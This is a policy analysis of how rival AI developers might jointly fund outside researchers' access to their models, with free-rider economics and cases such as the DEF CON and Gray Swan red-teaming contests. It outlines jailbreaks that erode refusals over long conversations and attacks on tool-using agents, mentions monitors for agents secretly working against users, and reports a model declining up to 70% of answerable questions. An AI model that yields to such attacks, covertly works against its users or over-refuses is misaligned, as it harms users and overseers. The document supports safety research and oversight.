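# Shared researcher access funded by rival AI developers, and the free-rider problem

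## How a shared researcher access scheme would work

AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models and offer or release them, test their models before and after release. They also let some outsiders test them, including university groups, non-profit evaluators, specialist firms and government institutes. Each developer mostly decides for itself whom to admit, to which model, for how long and on what terms. Under a pooled access scheme, competing developers would hand some of these decisions to an access body, a jointly funded organisation that would choose researchers and give them access to the models of every participating developer. No industry-wide scheme of this kind was publicly known by early December 2026, so any account of how one would work has to be inferred from current practice and proposals.

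### Why outsiders test models, and what access they need

A developer's own staff know its models best, but they also work towards a release date. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives pace and commercial pressure as reasons why even a well-meaning developer may have blind spots. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the paper with support from Google. The industry partly accepts this argument. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs for outsiders. They can check the developer's own tests, for instance by re-running one on which a model landed just below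 a danger threshold. They can study the same question with their own methods. Or they can bring expertise that the company lacks, as in classified fields. The Forum adds that few organisations can yet do such work rigorously and securely.

How much an outsider can find depends on what the developer hands over.

| What the researcher receives | What it makes possible | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
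| Ordinary use through an interface | Finding prompts that defeat the safeguards ("jailbreaks") and other visible misbehaviour | Little beyond what any customer sees |
| Use with safeguards reduced, such as a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse | Measuring what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | A tool ready for misuse |
| Fine-tuning, that is, further training on the researcher's own data | Drawing out capabilities that prompting leaves hidden | Training sets and bypass methods that would help an attacker |
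| Internals: token probabilities, activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), at the extreme the weights | Probes and attacks that catch behaviour which prompting misses | Architecture and, in the worst case, the model itself |
| Documents: training data, internal test results, safeguard designs | Checking the developer's claims and looking for gaps in its tests | Trade secrets and a map of the defences |

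Access is usually called black-box when researchers can send prompts and read answers, grey-box when they can see part of a model's internals, and white-box when they have a full view. Papers classify some kinds of access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts helpful-only models as black-box access and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) puts both in a separate "outside-the-box" group with source code and documents. An access body would have to choose one set of terms before it could issue an application form.

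In practice, most outsiders get only the access in the table's top row, and *Frontier AI Auditing* stresses that even that is at the developer's discretion. They may also get too little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design a new one or find out why an old one failed.

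### One project from application to publication

Suppose three university researchers notice that a chatbot refuses to help break into a computer network when asked at the start of a conversation, but sometimes complies after two hundred turns of harmless programming work. They want to know whether the models of five developers, A to E, share this weakness. They need each model both with its usual safeguards and with them off, because otherwise they could not tell whether a safeguard had worked or the model was incapable of the task. For two of the models, they would also like activations, to see whether an internal signal associated with refusal weakens as the conversation gets longer.

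The team sends the access body one proposal, which names the models, the access they need to each and why, and a plan for handling dangerous findings. Before the body can invite proposals, the developers must have told it which models they will open and how much access they will give. The scheme can fail unnoticed at this stage. If D offers only ordinary use, the team can count how often D's model refuses requests but cannot interpret the refusals. The developers' own safety teams may be working on the same research idea as a proposal, so the body has good reason to keep proposals from members' staff until it has made its choice.

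The body then vets the applicants. It checks their identity, the security of their machines and any ties to developers, and it asks independent specialists to judge the science. Developers hand over the decision about who gets access, which they now make themselves. They would probably insist on a right to object on security grounds. This concern is fair because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. But an unlimited right to object would let a company turn away the critics it liked least. A sensible rule would require the developer to state its grounds in writing and let the body decide.

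The body then allocates models and computing credits, which can be expensive even for a three-person project. Suppose the team runs 400 conversations of 200 turns each, with 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn. If the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, testing one version takes about 4 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, that is about $12,000. The project needs ten versions, so the total is roughly $120,000 before any discount for repeated text. Developers have to supply the credits, lift the rate limits that would otherwise leave the sample too small, and keep each version unchanged during the project. A developer could do all this and still supply a model that differs from the one its customers use, so the body would need some way to check.

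During the work, the team uses a controlled environment on the access body's machines and never holds a copy of a model. It sends requests to each developer's servers, which return answers or activations. The developers must build and maintain those connections, name someone to answer questions, and exempt the project from the automatic systems that suspend accounts for asking about break-ins. Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after the project ends. The standard remedies are expiring accounts, the minimum access the task requires, and logs of all activity.

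Two risks seem greater in a pooled scheme than in a one-to-one arrangement. A single break-in at the access body could expose the least guarded models of five companies. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A body that serves all of them would run this risk every day, which is a reason to have different staff handle each developer's documents.

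Now suppose the weakness turns up in the models of A, B and D. The body sends each of them the same report, with enough detail to reproduce the failure, and ranks its seriousness on a common scale. (The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a first version of such a scale for cyber misuse.) The developers must supply engineers who can confirm the flaw and repair it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to this step: standard reports of flaws, disclosure programmes that protect researchers acting in good faith, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect. But a good report also shows how to exploit the flaw, and the more companies receive it, the more places it can leak from. F, a developer outside the scheme, may well have the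 same weakness in its model. Warning F is right for public safety, but it also lets F free-ride in a small way, by getting for nothing what five rivals paid for.

Publication follows after a fixed interval, perhaps the ninety days common in software security. The developers have to consent to it in advance, before anyone knows the results. Otherwise B, whose model did worst, has a strong incentive to call the repair unfinished and ask for another month. The body may withhold the exact prompts, but it should not let members change the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, makes full editorial control one of its conditions for credible outside evaluation.

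### What the developers would pool

The project drew on four different things, and they do not behave alike.

Money is the simplest contribution, because a dollar from A is worth as much to the body as a dollar from E. It pays for the body's staff, reviewers and secure machines. Members also make in-kind (non-money) contributions of model access and computing credits, and one member's cannot replace another's. If B withholds its model, A cannot make up for it by giving more money. The body could buy ordinary use of B's model like any customer, but it could not buy a version without safeguards, however much A gave.

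Few people can set up safe access to a model's internals, and Charnock and colleagues count this shortage, alongside security, as one of the two main obstacles to wider outside access. A developer can sign the agreement and pay its fee but still contribute too little staff time, for example by taking three weeks to answer the body's emails.

The invented team also needs legal permission to test. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, which is what the team set out to do, so without written permission it risks losing its accounts or facing legal action. Granting permission costs a developer almost nothing, but each developer can grant it only for its own models. If four out of five developers do so, the team is still at risk when it tests the fifth's models.

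### How pooling differs from bilateral agreements and grants

Most existing arrangements are between one developer and one evaluator. In late 2026 OpenAI signed separate agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, and may talk to the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. A joint body would probably offer much less access at the start, since five rivals would have to agree on the terms and the most cautious of them would tend to set the limit. Deeper access is the main strength of bilateral deals, but OpenAI chose the four evaluators, and what they learn concerns only OpenAI.

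The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is closer to being a shared evaluator. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give it models before release, and it has completed more than 40 assessments, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports. But each company has its own agreement, and the centre exists to run the government's evaluations, so a university team with a good idea about long conversations has no obvious way to get access to the models through it.

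By contrast, a grant fund such as the industry's AI Safety Fund can pay a researcher's salary and computing bill, but funding alone doesn't give the researcher a helpful-only model, access to activations, or permission to do the research.

### The case for pooling

A joint body would reduce paperwork. If 40 research teams each wanted to test the models of five developers, they could need up to 200 separate agreements, each with its own security review. With a joint body, they would need 45, one for each team and one for each developer. This saving depends on the developers accepting the body's vetting as sufficient, because if each developer repeats the checks, the scheme only adds another layer of review. Hurel and colleagues describe wide differences between companies' access policies and no common framework for levels of access, so the developers would start some way from agreement.

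A better argument for shared access is that it makes results easier to compare, to the extent that the access is equal. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that outside results are hard to compare because assessors design their studies differently and no technical standards exist. Having one team run the same 400 conversations on five models removes much of that problem. It also produces a ranking, which the lowest-ranked company will dislike.

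Pooling would also make researchers less dependent on any single company. A team that relies on one developer for access has reason to think about its next application while it writes up its current project. If five developers funded a joint body, no single one could end the relationship. All five would still share some interests, such as avoiding findings that invite regulation, and pooling would not change that. The AI Evaluator Forum letter says that embedded evaluators, those who work inside a company, should not be owned or governed by frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Applied to an access body, those conditions would call for an independent board and contributions fixed years ahead. The letter also calls for several evaluators with differing views, which is a reason not to make one joint body the only route to access.

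A pooled scheme differs most from bilateral agreements in its usefulness for flaws that transfer between models. Longpre and colleagues cite jailbreaks and other flaws that work across different providers' systems as a reason for coordinated disclosure. When a researcher finds such a flaw under a bilateral agreement, the report goes to one company, perhaps under a confidentiality clause, and the others stay exposed until someone finds it again. A joint body would test the other models in the same week. The benefit depends on how many flaws transfer, and how completely. Researchers with deeper access under a bilateral agreement would probably find more of the flaws peculiar to one model.

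### The Frontier Model Forum as a possible host

The Forum is the obvious candidate if developers wanted to build such a body on an existing organization. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the list its director gave Congress in June 2026 (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the news list in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* showed no new members after that as of September 2026. All six are American, and xAI is not a member.

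Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria for entry. A firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have publicly acknowledged the risks, published guidelines for managing them, and set up review processes that can delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's work and to funding its safety efforts for at least three years. A company can trail the leaders by some months and still meet the first criterion, because the Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months.

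An access body would need steady funding like the three-year commitment. The Forum's governance fits less well. Representatives of the member firms make up its operating board, so an access body under that board would fail the independence condition in the evaluators' letter. The published criteria require evidence that a member supports third-party evaluation, but a firm can meet that requirement with evaluators it chooses, on its own terms. It does not have to open a model to researchers chosen by someone else.

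## What rival AI developers have pooled so far

Forum members and their rivals have pooled some resources, although the Forum does not require its members to open their models to researchers chosen by someone else. Four developers paid into a joint research fund, and six exchange information about attacks on their models. Competing companies have also supplied models to public hacking contests, given credits to a US government programme and, in one case, tested each other's models.

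### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the closest that developers have come to paying jointly for outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 with four philanthropic backers: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The joint announcement, published by OpenAI as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), puts the initial funding at over $10 million, though the Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its part, and says the partners expected more donors. The companies presented the fund as an important part of keeping a promise they had made to the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems.

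The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the fund at $12 million and names the donors but not the amount each gave, so neither each developer's share nor the split between companies and philanthropists is public. The total is very small compared with the revenue of the largest companies involved. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $307 billion for 2023, or $12 million roughly every twenty minutes. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $1.6 billion at the end of 2023, according to The Information. If the four developers had paid the whole $12 million equally, OpenAI's $3 million share would have been about 0.2% of its annualised revenue. Contributions this small are weak evidence of how the companies would respond if a joint body asked them for much more.

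The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first. It invited particular researchers to apply for the first round in 2024 and shared $4 million among 12 recipients. For the second round it published open calls in November and December 2024, with deadlines in January 2025. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025, and gave them just over $5.2 million. It made the awards in November 2025, about ten months after the deadlines, and the leading developers had released new models in the meantime. It is unclear how much of the delay came from Meridian's closure.

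The grants do not seem to have included access to models. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offers $350,000 to $600,000 per project, and its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents offers up to $500,000. Both calls request timetables, safety protocols and plans for handling dangerous findings. Neither mentions model access, computing credits or permission to attack a model's safeguards. Some grantees may have arranged these privately with a developer. But the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited first-round funding to research on deployed versions of models, and the call on agents repeated the condition. On a plain reading, that excludes unreleased models and versions without safeguards.

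The second-round projects mostly look feasible within those limits. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four outside evaluators, was funded to build monitors that look for signs of an AI agent secretly working against its users, without looking inside the model. A team at Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Neither project obviously needs more than a customer's access, though both must pay for it. The average second-round grant was about $475,000. The hypothetical project on long conversations would have spent roughly $120,000, a quarter of such a grant, on tokens from developers, some of them donors to the fund.

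The fund has produced things that all developers can use. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two sets of test questions that grantees had finished by June 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, but held them back for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. The virology test went to company safety teams, regulators and academics, and companies did not have to pay into the fund to receive it.

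That makes it a mild example of free-riding. A developer that gave nothing can run the 322 questions on its own model just as Anthropic can. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum after the fund's launch, and neither is on the Forum's list of the fund's supporters. They may still have contributed indirectly, since members help finance the Forum, whose staff now run the fund. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members had paid all of the 2025 revenue in equal shares, each would have given $500,000.

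The fund has lasted but shows no sign of growing. The two rounds total at least $9.2 million, leaving at most $2.8 million of the $12 million before administrative costs. The director's letter in the same annual report puts the total allocated at more than $10 million, so less may remain. The Forum is reserving the rest for narrow projects on urgent problems, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page, which lists no new contributions from developers.

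The change of manager also weakened the fund's formal independence. In its calls for proposals, Meridian told applicants that the fund was independent of its donors and that critical views of them would not rule out a grant. The Forum's board includes an executive from each of the four donor companies. Researchers submitted their second-round proposals before Meridian announced its closure, but the awards came afterwards, under the Forum.

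The Alignment Project, a later fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has raised more than the AI Safety Fund. It pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, and has drawn more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the project's £27 million. That is somewhat over $7 million, more than half of what the AI Safety Fund has raised from four developers and their philanthropic partners. The gift shows that a developer will disclose the size of its contribution, which the AI Safety Fund's donors have not done. Its larger size does not prove that OpenAI prefers a public manager to a joint industry one, because OpenAI's revenue had grown many times over since 2023.

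### Information about flaws and threats

Amazon and Meta do take part in the Forum's other main joint effort, an agreement to exchange information about the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. All six members signed it in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what members may share: flaws in models, including jailbreaks; threats, meaning people or methods that try to break into models or manipulate them; and dangerous capabilities found in testing. Company experts and lawyers spent about a year agreeing on this scope. During that time the Forum tried a simpler version, alerting other members' researchers when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI released reports on misuse.

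The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had since shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The Forum used this material to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses of the shared information. For instance, a company may train its model on artificial examples of a known safety gap, or test its own systems for a flaw reported by a rival. It may not use the information for anything unrelated to safety or security.

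The Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements at its member companies, but it names no repaired flaw and gives no count of the items shared. That makes the claim hard to assess. It also hides any free-riding among the members, because sharing is voluntary and the Forum does not publish who contributes. One company could supply most of the jailbreaks while another mainly reads them. Companies have reasons to hold back, some of which the brief itself acknowledges: members will share less if they fear punishment by regulators, legal liability or a loss to competitors. (The Forum says that its arrangements also comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.)

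The 2025 agreement restricts the exchange to members, which excludes outside researchers. Meserole, the Forum's director, described the exchange to Congress as a private channel. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an attacker could use a collection of working jailbreaks. But it also prevents a university team that finds a jailbreak from checking whether the companies already know about it, or whether one of them reported it to the others a year ago and some still have not fixed it.

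Outsiders receive only general guidance. The latest example is the Forum's scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it with CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Researchers can apply the scale to jailbreaks they find themselves, but it doesn't give them access to the jailbreaks that members exchange.

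Developers outside the Forum are also excluded. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try out sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working towards that. In August 2026 an Nvidia-led alliance of more than 120 organisations published plans for a separate exchange that would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports. Under the draft, the exchange would have independent governance and no single vendor would control its findings. It was still a proposal with an open call for ideas, so it is better evidence of demand for a wider exchange than of who would contribute.

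Members have also used the Forum to protect their business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through it to detect companies that train their own models on the output of American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. US officials estimate that such copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in annual profit, according to a person familiar with their findings. OpenAI confirmed its part in the effort, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies also have a safety argument, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But each company gains directly from catching copiers, so the exchange may not work as well when a company has to report an embarrassing weakness of its own.

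### Models supplied to public contests

Developers first put competing models on one platform for outsiders to test in August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, and Microsoft also took part. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, built the platform. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence ran the contest. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested the models.

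This was a wider group of companies than the four that launched the AI Safety Fund two months later. One likely reason is government attention. The White House had announced the developers' participation in May, and its science office promoted the event afterwards in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), which called it the first public assessment of its kind. A large developer that refused would have had to explain why. Taking part also likely appealed to developers because it cost little and exposed little, since visitors mostly saw what a paying customer could see.

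The testing was broad but shallow. In two and a half days, participants held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, from cybersecurity to misinformation, according to the organisers' report as quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. The conversations averaged about ten messages each. Each contestant had 50 minutes, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, so nobody could have found a weakness that appears only after two hundred turns. The contest still revealed many simpler failures, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, concluded that it had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems.

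People from Humane Intelligence and two of the model suppliers, Cohere and Google, wrote the report. They said they had done their analysis independently, and they gave the report to all their partners, including the companies, for review before publication. Advance review can catch errors and dangerous details, but it also gives companies a chance to object to unwelcome conclusions.

The DEF CON organisers did not repeat the contest in that form. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the 2024 contest, in which the AI Village invited participants to find major flaws in a single language model. The model was OLMo, which comes from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and which anyone can download. Using OLMo meant that the organisers did not have to persuade rival companies to take part, but also that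 the contest no longer compared those companies' products.

In 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, revived the multi-developer contest with the UK AI Security Institute. For a month, participants attacked AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Sponsors included the institute and several of the companies whose models were under attack, and the prizes totaled about $170,000. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times.

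Attacks that worked on one model in the contest often worked on others, which supported one argument for pooling. The organisers also turned the successful attacks into a standard test and ran it on 19 models, which gave developers a way to compare their results. Gray Swan has since held more competitions, but it designs each one and sets the targets, and participants compete for prizes. A researcher who has a different question or needs to see activations would need another form of access.

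### Credits that a public agency hands out

The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. Companies contribute in kind, and researchers at American institutions apply for computing time, data or access to models. Reviewers judge the applications, and the programme, rather than the companies, allocates the partners' donations alongside the government's own computers.

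Some of the donations were larger than the AI Safety Fund. Nvidia pledged about $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Donations of model access were smaller. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society, with up to $250,000 more for universities that serve minority students. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.

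These figures probably overstate what the companies gave up. A company values credits at its own prices, but providing them costs it only what it spends running machines that might otherwise sit partly idle. Cloud providers also gain when researchers learn to work on their systems. Even so, the pilot shows that competitors will let a public agency distribute their donations, at least when the donations are ordinary products. The pilot gives researchers no special right to test a donor's safeguards, and most of its projects use AI for science or engineering and don't examine the donors' models.

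The pilot continued after the administration that started it left office, and in 2025 the foundation invited bids to run an operations centre that would turn it into a permanent programme. Public money covers the agency's work, so companies don't have to agree on who pays for the pilot's staff. They would have to agree on that before setting up an access body funded only by industry.

### Two rivals test each other's models

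In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's ordinary developer API, with some external safeguards relaxed so they would not interrupt the tests. Each paid its own staff and gave the other access to its models, and there was no joint body to fund.

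Some of the results were unflattering. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models. The two companies used different tests, so their findings can't be used to rank the models, but each ran checks on the other's models that the other had not thought to run.

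Commercial relations were strained at the time. Wired reported at the start of August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI staff were using it in ways that broke Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. This exception is encouraging because it suggests that companies can keep safety testing separate from a business dispute, but it also shows how much that access depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

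Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI took no part, and the two companies called the exercise a pilot without announcing a permanent arrangement. Limiting it to two firms prevented free-riding, because either could refuse to open its models if the other did. With six companies, one could hold back, and the other five would have to continue without it or cancel the exercise for everyone. The swap also gave outside researchers no new access, because the companies chose the tests, the staff who ran them and the date of publication.

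### What developers pool readily and what they keep

The six cases involve different resources, and the developers gave up control over some of them much more easily than over others.

| Resource | Who pooled it | Who decided how it was used |
|---|---|---|
| Grant money | Four developers, with philanthropies | The Meridian Institute, then the Forum |
| Reports of flaws and threats | The six Forum members | The members; outsiders have no access |
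| Ordinary use of models | Eight suppliers at DEF CON, several in Gray Swan's contest | The contest organisers, for a few days or weeks |
| Computing and model credits | Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others | A public agency |
| Models with some safeguards relaxed | OpenAI and Anthropic, for each other | The two companies |
| Fine-tuning, model internals and confidential documents | Nobody, in any of these cases | Each developer, under separate agreements |

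Developers have handed control to others when the resource cost them little and revealed little that a customer could not find out, as with money, credits and ordinary access. They kept resources among themselves when those could help an attacker or a competitor, as with jailbreak collections and models with relaxed safeguards. Security explains only part of this, since developers do give trusted evaluators deeper access under separate agreements. None of these schemes has let a joint body choose who gets that deeper access.

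Long-term funding is also missing. The AI Safety Fund has been spending its original pledges, the contests were single events, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not commit to repeating their swap. The information exchange is the main industry-run arrangement that continues from year to year, and its benefits are the easiest for members to keep from outsiders. This fits the idea that companies keep contributing when they get something that non-contributors don't, but one case is not enough to establish it.

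Governments had a role in most of the cases in which outsiders received something. The White House pressed developers to help outside testers before the AI Safety Fund and the DEF CON contest, a US agency runs the research resource, and the British institute worked with Gray Swan. In the two cases the companies arranged among themselves, outsiders got publications but no access. So far, developers have shared with outside researchers mainly when a government asked them to, though the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI may change this.

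## Why a developer may leave the cost to others

Developers would share with outside researchers without government pressure if each gained more by sharing than by holding back. But a scheme can be worthwhile for a whole industry even when each firm pays more than it gains from its own contribution. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gives the best-known explanation of why.

Olson, an American economist, disputes the common belief that self-interested people who share a goal will work together to reach it. Suppose the firms in a competitive industry want a tariff on imports. They need a lobbying organisation, which costs money. If the campaign succeeds, every firm can charge a higher price, including those that gave nothing, so each would rather let the others pay. Olson calls the higher price a collective good, meaning one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a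 group once any member has it. He argues that a large group will not provide such a good, even if every member wants it, unless someone forces the members to pay or offers them a separate reward for paying. He points out that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism.

Six developers are not a large group, though, and Olson treats small groups differently. In a large organisation nobody notices when one member stops paying, so a member that leaves has no reason to fear that others will follow. In a group of six, a departure removes a sixth of the money and one of the models that researchers wanted to compare. Olson accepts that small groups may provide some of a collective good voluntarily, but he expects them to stop short of the amount that would be best for them. (He also expects small members to exploit large ones,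 which matters once the developers differ in size.)

### What an outsider can use

The same thing can be a collective good for some people and a private good for others. Olson's example is a parade, which people in tall buildings along the route can watch for free while others have to buy a seat in the stands.

The output of an access body divides in a similar way. Suppose again that developers A to E pay and F stays outside. F can read the published findings and run the researchers' tests on its own model, as any developer can with the virology questions that the AI Safety Fund paid for. F also gains if the research makes the public trust AI products more, since few customers will check who paid for it. But F does not get a private report on its own model. If it reads that long conversations weaken the safeguards of three rivals, it must find out for itself whether its own model has the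 same flaw. F may also learn of the problem three months after the members did, unless the body chooses to warn it.

Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) analysed goods that fall between purely private and purely public, such as a shared swimming pool, where members split the cost and can keep others out. Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) quotes his view that few goods, if any, are completely collective. On this view, an access body might avoid the free-rider problem by selling membership mainly for the private reports, with the published research as a by-product.

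Developers can already buy private testing. OpenAI has its own agreements with four evaluators, so a joint body's report on an OpenAI model is worth little more to the company than what it would pay one of them for the same work. A confidential comparison with rivals' models would be harder to buy elsewhere, because the rivals would also have to give the evaluator access to their models.

### A worked example with six developers

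Suppose six identical developers each decide whether to contribute to an access body. A contribution costs 1 and pays for research worth 0.3 to every developer, including the contributor. The contributor also gets a private report worth 0.2. The units are arbitrary and the values are illustrative.

| Number contributing | Each contributor nets | Each outsider gets | Net gain to all six |
|---|---|---|---|
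| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | – | 6.0 |

A developer that contributes alone pays 1 and gets 0.5 back. If all six contribute, each nets 1.0, but one that leaves the other five to pay gets 1.5. A developer gains 0.5 by dropping out, however many others contribute, because it saves 1 and loses only the 0.3 and 0.2 that its own contribution brought it. If every developer takes the others' choices as given, nobody contributes and each misses a gain of 1.0.

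However, a developer that drops out may change what the others do. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) examines when such a change is enough to keep members from leaving a group. It studies a cartel whose members restrict output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel earn more than its members because they get the high price without cutting their own output. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler, who observed that the promoter of a merger gets from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

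M(k) is a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and O(k) is an outsider's. The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, so O(k − 1) ≤ M(k). It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining, so M(k + 1) ≤ O(k). d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that with a finite number of identical firms, some cartel always meets both conditions. A member considering leaving has to account for the fall in price its departure would cause. In one of their examples, the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

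An access body has no price that falls when a member leaves, so something else has to deter departures. Suppose the remaining members close the body whenever they would lose by continuing. With three contributors, each nets 0.1. If one leaves, the other two would lose 0.2 each by continuing, so they close the body, and the one that left gets 0 instead of the 0.1 it would get by staying. A fourth developer has no reason to join, because it gets 0.9 outside and would net only 0.4 inside. The stable coalition therefore has three members and achieves half of the gain available to six.

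Even three members are not guaranteed. Nobody wants to contribute alone, so a body with no members is also stable. Each developer would much rather be one of the three outsiders than one of the three members, so all six may wait for others to join first.

Let c be the cost of contributing, s the benefit of one contribution to every developer, m the contributor's private benefit and n the number of developers. The free-rider problem arises when s + m < c < ns + m, meaning that one developer loses by contributing but all of them gain if everyone does. The stable coalition has k members, where k is the smallest whole number for which ks + m is at least c. Here k must be at least 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67, so the coalition has three members. An additional member-only benefit greater than c − s − m, here 0.5, would make contributing worthwhile whatever the others did.

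The number of developers does not affect the size of the stable coalition. With twelve developers it would still have three members, and they would achieve only a quarter of the possible gain. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, similarly found that treaties no third party can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource. Making the research more useful would not necessarily attract more members either. If each contribution were worth 0.6 to every developer instead of 0.3, two contributors could cover their own costs, and the stable coalition would shrink to two.

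Developers would face the choice every year, which can help sustain cooperation. Suppose all six contribute each year, and all stop for good if one drops out. A developer that drops out gets 1.5 once instead of 1.0 a year, so it does better to stay if it values next year's gain at more than a third of this year's. But the five others would each still net 0.7 a year without the defector, so they would be tempted to keep contributing, and the defector could count on that. Barrett also studied a repeated version of his problem in which countries may use only punishments that they would not later agree to drop. He again found that treaties achieve little when many countries are involved.

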